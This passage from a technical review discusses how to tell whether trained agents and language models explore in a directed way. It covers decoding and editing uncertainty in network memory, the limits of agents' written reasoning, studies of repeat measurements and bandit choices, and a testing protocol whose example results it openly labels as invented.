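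The histories have to be chosen carefully, because uncertainty usually changes together with simpler quantities. In the running example, an ideal reasoner's belief about the unknown arm's rate has a standard deviation of 0.289 before any pull, 0.224 after one success and one failure, and 0.104 after ten of each. The expected payout is 0.5 in all three cases, so a decoder cannot succeed on these histories by reading the agent's reward estimate, but it could succeed by counting pulls. Adding a history with 19 successes and one failure helps, because it has the same 20 pulls as the ten-of-each history but a standard deviation of only 0.060. Varying the number of pulls of the known arm stops the decoder from relying on elapsed time.

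High accuracy can also come from the decoder itself or from the data. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to intervene, and only about 13% of its test cases call for intervention. A decoder that always answered "no" would be right about 87% of the time, so the paper uses measures that correct for this imbalance. A powerful decoder may also calculate the uncertainty itself from traces of the raw history that the network never combines. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends control tasks, in which the same decoder learns arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well, its accuracy on the real quantity is little evidence that the network represents that quantity.

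Even a decoder that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives an example from language models writing rhymes. A decoder can find the rhyme in a model's activity at the end of a line, but the rhyme word may be there only because the model attended to it, without any later step using it.

### Comparing a trained agent with an optimal one

Mikulik and colleagues compared whole agents instead of decoding one quantity. They trained recurrent networks, which update a memory at each step, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks of 20 steps each. In a prediction task, the network gave probabilities for the next observation, such as the next flip of a coin of unknown bias. They chose tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of the evidence. For the bandits, they used Gittins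 indices to compute its choices. They trained ten networks per task and compared each with the optimal agent over 500 episodes.

For prediction tasks, they summed the KL divergence between the two agents' predictions over every step. For bandits, they compared rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both measures. Networks that behaved differently early in training also converged on the same behavior.

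To compare the internal computations, they asked whether each agent could *simulate* the other. In a bandit with two arms that pay 1 or 0, the optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm. The trained network's memory held 512. For each direction, Mikulik and colleagues trained a translator $\phi$ that converts the memory of agent $N$ into a memory for agent $M$ after the same history. They measured two errors:

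$$D_s = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(s_N) - s_M \rVert^2, \qquad D_o = d\big(\text{output of } N \text{ from } s_N,\ \text{output of } M \text{ from } \phi(s_N)\big)$$

The state error $D_s$ is small if the translated memory matches $M$'s actual memory. The output error $D_o$ is small if $M$, starting from the translated memory, performs as $N$ does. If both errors are small in both directions, the two agents carry out equivalent computations.

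Both errors were small when the translator converted the network's memory into the optimal agent's. When it converted the optimal agent's memory into the network's, the network acting from that memory did not always match the optimal agent's output. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent the same counts but may put the network in different states. If so, the counts don't determine which state the translator should produce.

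The most important control was a set of untrained networks, whose state error in the bandit tasks was often about as small as that of the trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which a large random network sends almost every history to its own memory state. A translator can then recover the counts even though the network never learned to use them. An experimenter who decodes uncertainty from a trained agent should therefore repeat the test on an untrained copy.

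The results are good evidence that training on many tasks can build something close to a belief into an agent's memory, but weaker evidence about any particular detour. The bandit comparison uses reward, which barely changes when an agent makes a wrong choice near the break-even point. The measures do not identify which pulls gave up immediate reward. The replayed histories came from the trained networks, so the comparison does not cover situations that these networks would rarely reach.

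Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on harder tasks, including a version of the eleven-armed problem in which the eleventh arm reveals which of the others gives a reward of 5. An agent trained with RL² learned to pull the revealing arm first but did not use the information consistently, and its memory remained far from the optimal agent's belief. A second agent, which also learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards, found the optimal policy, and its memory matched that belief much more closely. So an agent can learn to seek the right information without learning to use it consistently. The comparison does not prove that the better memory caused the better choices, since the extra training could have improved both.

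An agent's memory can also hold a distorted belief. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) estimated uncertainty from the memories of ordinary meta-trained agents and found the estimates overconfident. Such an agent might stop exploring earlier than an ideal reasoner would, even if the timing is sensible given its own estimate.

### Editing the uncertainty

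To find out whether a network uses the uncertainty it encodes, the experimenter has to change that uncertainty. If this is done by swapping memory between two runs, the swap has to be limited to the part that is supposed to carry the uncertainty. Swapping the entire memory doesn't test this, because a recurrent agent's action probabilities depend only on its memory and its current input. An agent given another run's whole memory will act as it would have in that run, whatever the reason for its choices.

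With a linear decoder, the smallest edit that moves the decoded uncertainty from $\hat u$ to a target $u^*$ is

$$z' = z + \frac{u^* - \hat u}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Suppose a display shows the agent that the unknown arm's rate is 0.5, so its uncertainty about that arm should be zero. The experimenter leaves the display unchanged and raises the decoded uncertainty to 0.289, the value for an untried arm. The table gives the chance that each agent then pulls the unknown arm, if the edit changes only its uncertainty.

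| Agent | No edit, 40 pulls left | Uncertainty raised, 40 pulls left | Uncertainty raised, one pull left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Softmax on immediate reward, $\tau = 0.1$ | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Novelty habit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a directed agent still pulls the arm when only one pull is left, this suggests that the edit accidentally raised its estimate of the payout above 0.6. The experimenter should also add a random vector of the same length, to check that disturbance alone does not produce detours. In a problem with two unfamiliar arms, B and C, raising the agent's uncertainty about B should make it probe B and not C.

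The reverse translation by Mikulik and colleagues already includes an edit of this kind. It implants an optimal agent's belief in a network's memory, but it replaces the whole belief and measures the result by reward.

### Maps and plans in a language model

An edit can fail even when a decoder works. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B mazes drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal by the shortest route. It chose fewer optimal moves in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. Irrelevant objects did affect its moves. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

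Arghal and colleagues then trained decoders to identify the contents of each square from the model's activity before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 mazes, a nonlinear decoder was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal in the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of direction. But the decoder also made errors, and on the largest mazes 61% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze.

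They also decoded the model's upcoming moves. If the decoder were solving the maze by itself, a larger one should have done better, so they compared decoders with one, two and four layers. The four-layer decoder did not consistently do better. The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned.

The causal test used *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run into another. The two runs differed in the position of the goal or the model, so no move was optimal in both. Copying a single layer's activity changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs. Copying all layers at once always changed it. In 144 control runs, where the correct move was the same in both mazes, the move never changed.

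Other layers may hold the same information as the patched one, so the failure of single-layer patching does not show that the model ignored the maze. All-layer patching replaces nearly all the computation at the patched position, so its success is weak evidence too. A more useful test would patch something in between, such as a group of layers or a specific direction within them. The experiment also involved no information-seeking, since the model could see the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of it, but even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly, so they could not separate poor ability from lack of direction.

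### Uncertainty about the world and spread in the actions

A model's uncertainty can be completely separate from how varied its choices are, though some experiments change the variety and describe this as changing the uncertainty. A directed agent facing the untried arm has an uncertainty of 0.289 about the arm's rate, but its action entropy is 0 because it always pulls that arm. A softmax agent with $\tau = 0.1$ has an action entropy of 0.58 nats even when it has been told the rate and has no uncertainty about it. An edit that raised the directed agent's action entropy would make it probe less often.

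Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, altered the entropy of a model's actions. They had the language model Mixtral-8x7B choose repeatedly between two buttons whose payouts varied with a standard deviation of 10. The model committed to one button after a few presses, even when both had the same average payout. Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed this before the model stopped producing valid answers.

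Their method, *activation steering*, adds a fixed vector to the model's activity while it writes. For each prompt $t$ in run $k$, they sampled 25 replies, calculated the entropy $H_{k,t}$ of the chosen buttons and recorded the activity $z_{k,t}$. The vector is

$$v \propto \sum_k \sum_t H_{k,t}\,\big(z_{k,t} - \bar z_k\big)$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average activity in the run. If the entropy never changed within a run, that run would contribute nothing, so $v$ points in the direction in which activity and action entropy rise together.

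Adding the vector raised action entropy far more than temperature did, and the model kept switching buttons for longer. Shuffling the vector's components removed the effect, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. A vector from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines. In the model's written thoughts, words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" replaced "reinforces" and "maximize".

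Rahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions, but the vector comes from spread in the actions, not from an ideal reasoner's belief about the buttons. Entropy also fell quickly over each run, so the vector may partly encode how short the history is. A test for directed exploration would check whether the steered model prefers the button it has pressed less, and whether that preference disappears on the last press.

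### Uncertainty features in open-ended play

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 attempts, the language model LLaMA3.1-70B found 25 elements on average and people found 42. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason, found 177.

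Pan and colleagues scored each element in two ways. *Empowerment* is how many further discoveries the element is likely to open up. Uncertainty is

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is how often the player has used element $e$. At attempt 100, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used nine times scores 0.68. Within any attempt, the score therefore ranks elements only by how rarely the player has used them, which makes it closer to novelty than to uncertainty about a particular combination.

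Pan and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's activity as a set of separate features, on each layer of LLaMA3.1-70B. The feature that best matched uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the one that best matched empowerment was in layer 72, with a correlation of 0.55. The features most closely related to the model's choices were in layer 1. They infer that the model chooses an element before it computes the element's potential.

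Their edits give stronger evidence for the empowerment feature than for the uncertainty feature. Setting the empowerment feature to zero reduced the model's reliance on empowerment, as expected. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too little data to analyse. That edit may have removed something the model needs just to follow the game, so it is not evidence that uncertainty drove exploration. In the smaller LLaMA3.1-8B, the same edit left enough valid moves to analyse and lowered both the fitted weight on uncertainty and the number of discoveries. Even there, the loss of general ability could explain part of the change.

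Newer work edits uncertainty more precisely but mostly measures the effect on what the model writes. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) tests a model with the question of when the current Dalai Lama was born. Adding an ambiguity vector makes the model write that "Dalai Lama" could refer to several people, and subtracting it makes the model write that the question is clear. *U-Space* (2026) tracks several kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and incompleteness, through a model's reasoning and induces them by steering. Giving a steered model a search tool that carries a penalty for use would show whether it accepts the penalty to find the answer.

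*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measures information-seeking without the edit. Models following instructions to place pieces asked more questions when their stated beliefs about which piece was meant were more spread out. Almost all the questions named the easily confused piece, so they targeted the missing fact. But hard instructions could increase both the spread of beliefs and the number of questions, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show reliable targeting.

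### How much weight written reasoning can bear

The reasons a language model writes down before acting may not match its choices, so internal measurements may still be needed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the two match in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, reaction or material in seven datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they avoided uncertain candidates more than any of the statistical strategies that estimated the candidates' value.

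A separate language model scored how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore. The scores did not correlate with two measures of how unfamiliar the chosen experiments were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the experiments covered. Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures. The correlations became positive when the models could use a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty, and grew stronger when the experimenters also removed the list of past results from the prompt.

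Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but cannot tell which candidates are uncertain. The models' improvement with the tool supports this explanation over the simpler one that they write about exploring out of habit. Under either explanation, a model's statement that it is exploring is poor evidence that its action was informative.

Written reasoning may also follow a decision instead of producing it. In *Why2Speak*, before the model had written any reasoning, a decoder identified which of five categories a case belonged to 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Rahn and colleagues followed one run word by word, sampling 20 complete replies after each word to see how often the model chose the first button. Early in the run, the words of its reasoning gradually settled the choice, but by the seventeenth press they no longer affected it.

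The same resampling can test a stated reason. If a model writes that it does not yet know an arm's rate and then pulls that arm, the experimenter can replace the sentence with one saying that it does know and sample the rest of the reply again. If the stated reason leads the model to pull the arm, the replacement should greatly change how often it does so. Twenty replies give a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so detecting a modest effect takes several hundred replies. The experimenter has to resample whole replies rather than read the probability of the final answer, because Arghal and colleagues found that this probability approaches 1 once the model has finished reasoning, however uncertain it was before.

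## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A language model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted, so an observer has to judge it mainly by its choices. Most of the earlier tests still apply, because an experimenter can replay a history by putting it in the prompt. Noise, instructions and training need different handling.

### Noise, prompts and hidden training

Sampling temperature in a language model applies to each word, not to each action. If the model answers with a single word, temperature 0 amounts to greedy evaluation. If it reasons first, temperature 0 picks the most probable next word at every step, which may not lead to the most probable action. Suppose 40% of sampled replies open the same way and choose the known arm, while the other 60% open in several ways, each less common, and choose the unknown arm. The model then picks the unknown arm 60% of the time when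 it samples and never at temperature 0.

Replies can also vary at temperature 0, because providers process requests in changing batches and on different machines, and tiny rounding differences can change a close choice between two words. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, ran five models at temperature 0 through a service that spread the calls for one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, over five or six hosting companies. Averages can still be stable. When they reran their original prompts for three of the models, the average behavior they measured moved by at most 1.1 percentage points. An observer should therefore repeat runs even at temperature 0, and not treat one reply as the agent's fixed choice.

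A prompt can produce the behavior the experimenter is looking for. A model that tries an unknown arm after reading "explore both options" may only be following an instruction. Less obvious wording matters too. When Karim and Keon added one sentence giving the models a laboratory role, the share of measurements that were repeats fell by 3 to 10 percentage points.

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model, so they usually cannot vary its entropy bonus or train a matched control. They also don't know what was in its training data. Karim and Keon gave Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a published protein dataset with the real amino-acid letters and asked it to search for the best variant. In 11 of 20 attempts, it named the best variant in the first round. Four random picks from the working variants would include the best one only 0.035% of the time. The model had likely memorized the answer, though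 an observer could mistake the result for skilled exploration. The main experiments therefore used scrambled letters or an artificial dataset.

### Repeating measurements that have nothing left to reveal

Karim and Keon's experiment simulates a laboratory. A candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, which gives 160,000 candidates, each with a true value that the agent never sees. The agent places four orders in each of 15 rounds, for 60 measurements in all. The environment rejects orders for all but the best 7% of candidates and prompts the agent for a replacement. A successful order returns the candidate's true value plus random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value. The agent's score is the true value of the one candidate it nominates at the end.

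Only the final nomination counts, so no measurement gives up immediate reward, but each repeat uses a measurement that the agent could have made on a new candidate. To find out how much repetition helps, Karim and Keon ran a scripted strategy called the guessing rule, which tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. On the grid, their artificial dataset, its final pick was worth 7.71 on average with no re-tests and 7.87 with one per round, out of a possible 8.76. On data from a real protein, GB1, it did best with no re-tests. The ten best candidates on the grid lie within a third of the noise's standard deviation of each other, so one reading easily puts them in the wrong order. On GB1, the ten best are spread over about three standard deviations.

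| Agent | Grid: slots spent re-testing | Grid: value of final pick | GB1: slots spent re-testing | GB1: value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

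Three models used most of their budget on repeat measurements, including some of the starting candidate, whose value the prompt had already given. On the grid, they chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but the best of those was about 1 point below the best possible, compared with 0.67 points for the guessing rule.

An agent that overestimates the noise could still be re-testing heavily out of sensible caution. To test this, Karim and Keon removed the noise, so that a second reading of any candidate only repeated the first. After seeing their first repeat, the three models still used between 52% and 98% of their remaining slots on candidates that already had a reading, depending on the model and the prompt. Removing the noise lowered this share in all 15 combinations of model and prompt, by between 1 and 35 percentage points.

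The models had to notice for themselves that the readings were exact, but in a separate one-round test they were told so. Every candidate in that test was also valid, so trying something new carried no risk of rejection. Each model filled four slots after seeing the same seven rounds of past measurements.

| Share of slots spent on repeats | Exact readings, and the prompt says so | Noisy readings, and the prompt says so |
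|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 55.8% | 94.2% |

This applies the experiment of supplying the answer to measurement error. An agent that repeated measurements only to learn from them would have a zero in the first column. The difference between the columns, 38 to 50 points, is the part of the re-testing that responds to uncertainty. The rest continues even when the agent has nothing to learn from it. Each of those re-tests uses a slot without being a probe, although it looks like careful checking in a log of orders.

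Sampling noise doesn't explain the re-testing. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the re-testing share by about a point or less for Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, and lowered it by 5.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 90%. Avoiding rejected orders explains little of it either. When rejections carried no penalty, the models still used at least 75% of their slots on repeats, against 24% for the guessing rule.

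Karim and Keon then gave the three models different kinds of help. A running summary of each candidate's readings, with averages and standard errors, changed re-testing by −0.9 to +4.4 points, and a description of how the dataset was built changed it by −4.7 to +1.5 points. A list of ten untried candidates cut it by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. On GB1, where Gemini and DeepSeek had been measuring only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign, the list raised the value of their final picks by more than three points.

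Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying. The models were no worse than the guessing rule at naming valid candidates, but they proposed far fewer. About 72% of their new names were rejected, compared with 74% for the rule. A statistical model had also ranked the names on the list by predicted value, so testing the models with an unranked list would show how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

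Having Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before each round lowered re-testing by 7 to 12 points and raised the number of different candidates by 4 to 7, but their final picks got worse, mainly because the new candidates were poorer. Judged by the number of new options, exploration would have appeared to improve.

Karim and Keon could not retrain the commercial models, but they trained small networks on the same task. When tested on a second protein, PhoQ, networks trained on both artificial data and GB1 spent 68% of their slots re-testing and did no better than ordering untried candidates at random. Retraining with an entropy bonus five times as large cut re-testing to 3% and clearly improved the final picks. Training that narrows an agent's choices too early can therefore cause heavy re-testing in this task. The companies that trained the language models would have to check whether the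 same thing happened in theirs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error. In 78% of its grid campaigns, it nominated a candidate it had measured only once. It lost 0.38 points by picking the wrong candidate among those it had measured, while the guessing rule lost 0.23 this way. Karim and Keon reconstructed its campaigns and replaced the last round of orders with re-tests of its three leading candidates. This recovered only 23% of the loss, because the model ended its campaigns with dozens of candidates it had measured once.

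GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, is the newest of the five models and came closest to adjusting its behavior to the problem. It re-tested less than half as often on GB1 as on the grid, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly changed. Its final picks on GB1 were also slightly better than the guessing rule's, but it nominated the same candidate in 12 of 30 campaigns, and a tie is still possible after accounting for that repetition. Karim and Keon ran the exact-reading tests only on the three models that re-tested heavily, so it is unclear how much of Sol's re-testing is habit.

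### Fitted exploration in reasoning and non-reasoning models

The models fitted in the human experiments break down an agent's choices in more detail. In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three standard language models and three reasoning models on a two-armed task with ten pulls per game and compared them with 45 people who had done the same task. They fitted the probit model described earlier to these choices and to those of three algorithms with known rules. In that model, $w_2$ measures the pull toward the more uncertain option and $w_3$ measures randomness that grows with total uncertainty.

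| Agent | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| Gemini, standard | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | −0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, reasoning | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.66 | 1.95 |
| People | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Thompson sampling | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −0.56 | −0.10 |

The standard models had almost no pull toward uncertainty, while all three reasoning models had a clear one. Neither algorithm in the last two rows has an uncertainty bonus, so both should have a $w_2$ of 0, and a pure Thompson sampler should have a $w_3$ of 1. The fitted weights differ from these values, so the numbers are not exact. One likely cause is that this Thompson sampler had to learn how variable the payouts were, while the fitted model assumes a learner that already knows. The error pushed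 $w_2$ down for both algorithms, so it is unlikely to explain the positive weights in the reasoning models.

Every game had the same length, as in the human experiment, so the data do not show whether the reasoning models' preference for uncertain arms grows with the horizon. This preference did not bring them more reward. Over ten pulls, they lost 14.0 to 15.7 points compared with always choosing the better arm, while the standard models lost 10.7 to 13.5.

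A second task had four arms whose average payouts drifted over 300 pulls. The fitted uncertainty bonus was 0.88 for people and negative for every language model, from −2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 to −8.0 for GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration effectively. But the fitted bonus was also negative, at −10.0, for the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which has a built-in bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm treats payouts as fixed, so its uncertainty about an arm grows little while that arm goes unpulled, whereas the fitted model assumes a learner who knows that payouts drift. The language models were told only that the machines gave uncertain rewards over time. Their negative bonuses may therefore reflect a wrong belief about the task, which an experimenter could test by telling them that payouts drift.

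These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the estimates for them are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The prompt also told each model that it was a real human player, which could have made its choices more human-like. The design is still worth repeating on newer systems, especially the fits to algorithms with known rules.

### Variety between attempts

Researchers who train language-model agents often measure exploration by how much an agent's attempts differ. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* uses this measure alongside success rates. In that study, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had up to three attempts at each training task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection and started again from the same position. Reward from later attempts counted toward its earlier actions. A comparison model had standard training with the same number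 of attempts, but each was independent.

To measure variety, the researchers sampled many attempts at each task, grouped the identical ones and calculated the entropy of the groups. The model trained across attempts had higher entropy than the one with standard training. But the untrained model had the highest entropy and solved only 1–7% of tasks on its first attempt.

An example shows why variety cannot separate directed from random exploration. A prize is in one of four boxes, and an agent has three attempts to find it. One agent picks a box at random every time. Another picks at random among the unopened boxes. A third always opens boxes 1, 2 and 3 in order until it finds the prize.

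| Agent | Entropy of first choice | Finds the prize within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random every time | 1.39 nats | 58% |
| Random among unopened boxes | 1.39 nats | 75% |
| Fixed order | 0 | 75% |

The first two agents vary equally in their first choice, but only the first uses what it learns. The third does not vary at all and does as well as the second. The first agent differs from the other two in how its next choice depends on the last result.

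For this reason, success over several attempts is better evidence. In Minesweeper, where the board hides the mines, the model trained across attempts solved 44% of tasks on the first attempt, 66% within two and 74% within three. The best model with standard training solved 52%, 55% and 55%. On the second attempt, then, the model trained across attempts solved about 40% of the tasks it had failed on the first, while the model with standard training solved about 6%. This is good evidence that the model trained across attempts used what its failed attempt had revealed.

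The result is weaker evidence that the model played its first attempt in order to learn. An agent that gives up early reward for information should score lower on its first attempt, as this model did. But the model with standard training had three times as many first attempts to learn from in each update, which could also explain its higher score. Success also rose from 42% to 56% over three attempts in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the whole board is visible, so some of the improvement comes from correcting mistakes. A direct test would tell the agent in advance whether it has one attempt or three and compare how it plays the first.

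Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measure how often at least one of eight sampled attempts succeeds. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, the success rate of its most probable attempt rose from 16% to 26%, but the chance that at least one of eight would succeed fell from 47% to 34%. They call this exploration collapse, and it shows that training narrowed the model's behavior. But none of the eight attempts can use the results of another, so the measure captures how much the attempts vary, not whether the agent seeks information.

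### Searches that settle too early

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested language models on search tasks with exact feedback. In one, a hidden curve has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. The model picks a point, learns the height there and picks another. Its score is the greatest height it found divided by the curve's maximum height. In another task, the model moves along the branches of a tree. Some paths start well and then stop improving, while others start poorly but end much higher.

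With 48 queries, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.72 on the curve and 0.63 on the tree, while simple scripted searches scored 0.97 and 0.96. More queries did not reliably help, since GPT-5 had scored 0.85 on the curve with 36. In its logs, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, made its first six queries in different places and the remaining 42 around low hills.

The baselines have an advantage that the score doesn't reflect. The people who designed the curve problem also wrote its baseline script, which spends 80% of its queries on widely spread points, a strategy that suits a problem with one narrow peak. A model that expects smooth curves has some reason to stay near a good point. An observer would have to state in the prompt how the curves are generated and test the model again before calling its search irrational.

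Splitting the query budget gives stronger evidence of poor search. JafariRaviz and colleagues divided the 48 queries among four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result, which raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run could have made the same 48 queries, so the division cannot help an ideal searcher. It helped the model because each run started without an early result to settle on. Since the runs shared no information, the gain came from variety between them. Replacing the history with six periodic summaries also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve from 0.33 to 0.62. These summaries listed the gaps the model had not searched, so they also pointed it toward what it didn't know.

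### How much a question can tell the agent

When an agent gathers information by asking questions, an observer can calculate how much each question should reveal. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* for a version of the game Battleship. The captain searches for hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board, with up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. A partner who can see the ships answers the questions, sometimes wrongly.

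Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the captain has seen, that the true answer is yes, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the partner gives the wrong answer. The *expected information gain* of the question, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. As with the decoy arm, the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from chance, here the partner's mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no is worth 0.53 bits, the maximum. A question with a 10% chance of a yes is worth 0.21 bits, and one whose answer the captain already knows is worth nothing.

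In Grand and colleagues' games, 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, a small model, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o had zero expected information gain. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. Ranking by the number of questions alone would have put the weaker models ahead, because they asked 14 to 15 per game, while people and GPT-5 asked about 8.

Grand and colleagues then had each model propose up to ten questions and used the formula to select the best one. This almost eliminated the worthless questions, but accuracy rose by less than 0.03 for both weaker models. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of ship squares hit with the share of shots that hit. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.76. The formula measures only how much uncertainty an answer removes. To find a question's value, an observer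 has to calculate how much the answer would improve the next shots.

The game is also a weak test of whether a captain will give up shots for information, because asking a question does not use one up. If each question used up one or more shots, the game would show whether a captain still asks when the answer is worth the lost shots and stops when it is not.

### A protocol for one agent

The following protocol tests a commercial model that the observer can only query. It takes 1,500 runs, and each needs only one reply.

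In the prompt, the observer describes the running example, in which one machine always pays 0.6 and the other pays 1 at an unknown rate and 0 otherwise, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The observer also gives the number of pulls left and asks for the highest total, without mentioning exploring, learning or curiosity. Stating how the rate arises removes most of the doubt about the prior. The observer writes 20 versions of the prompt, shuffles the names and order of the machines, and runs each version ten times in each of five conditions, at the agent's normal temperature. The last column gives invented results for one agent.

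| Condition | Directed agent tries the unknown machine first | Example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate unknown, 40 pulls left | 100% | 85% |
| Notice gives the rate of a machine that is out of order | 100% | 80% |
| Notice gives the unknown machine's rate as 0.5 | 0 | 24% |
| Rate unknown, one pull left | 0 | 22% |
| Rate unknown, 40 pulls left, known machine pays 0.9 | 0 | 35% |

The irrelevant notice lowers the example agent's rate by 5 points and the relevant one lowers it by a further 56, so most of its first pulls depend on missing information. The 95% interval for the 56-point difference is about ±8 if all runs are independent. Runs that share a wording are not independent, so the observer should calculate the difference for each of the 20 wordings and base the interval on how much those differences vary.

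The fall to 22% with one pull left rules out plain Thompson sampling, which ignores the horizon. In the last condition, trying the unknown machine isn't worthwhile, because the sure 0.9 exceeds that machine's Gittins index of 0.81. The example agent still tries it 35% of the time, somewhat more often than when it has nothing to learn, so it slightly overvalues information.

To investigate the 22%, the observer runs five wordings of the one-pull condition 20 times each at temperature 0. If the agent always picks the unknown machine for some wordings and never for others, its remaining detours are a fixed response to the text. If it never picks the unknown machine under any wording, the detours probably came from sampling noise.

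The next step tests whether the agent uses what it finds. The observer gives the agent a history with one pull of the unknown machine and three pulls left. That pull is a success in 100 trials and a failure in another 100. The agent should pull the machine again only after a success.

The observer should run the conditions in mixed order and repeat the first one at the end. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and a shift between the first and last batches would mean the conditions did not all test the same agent.
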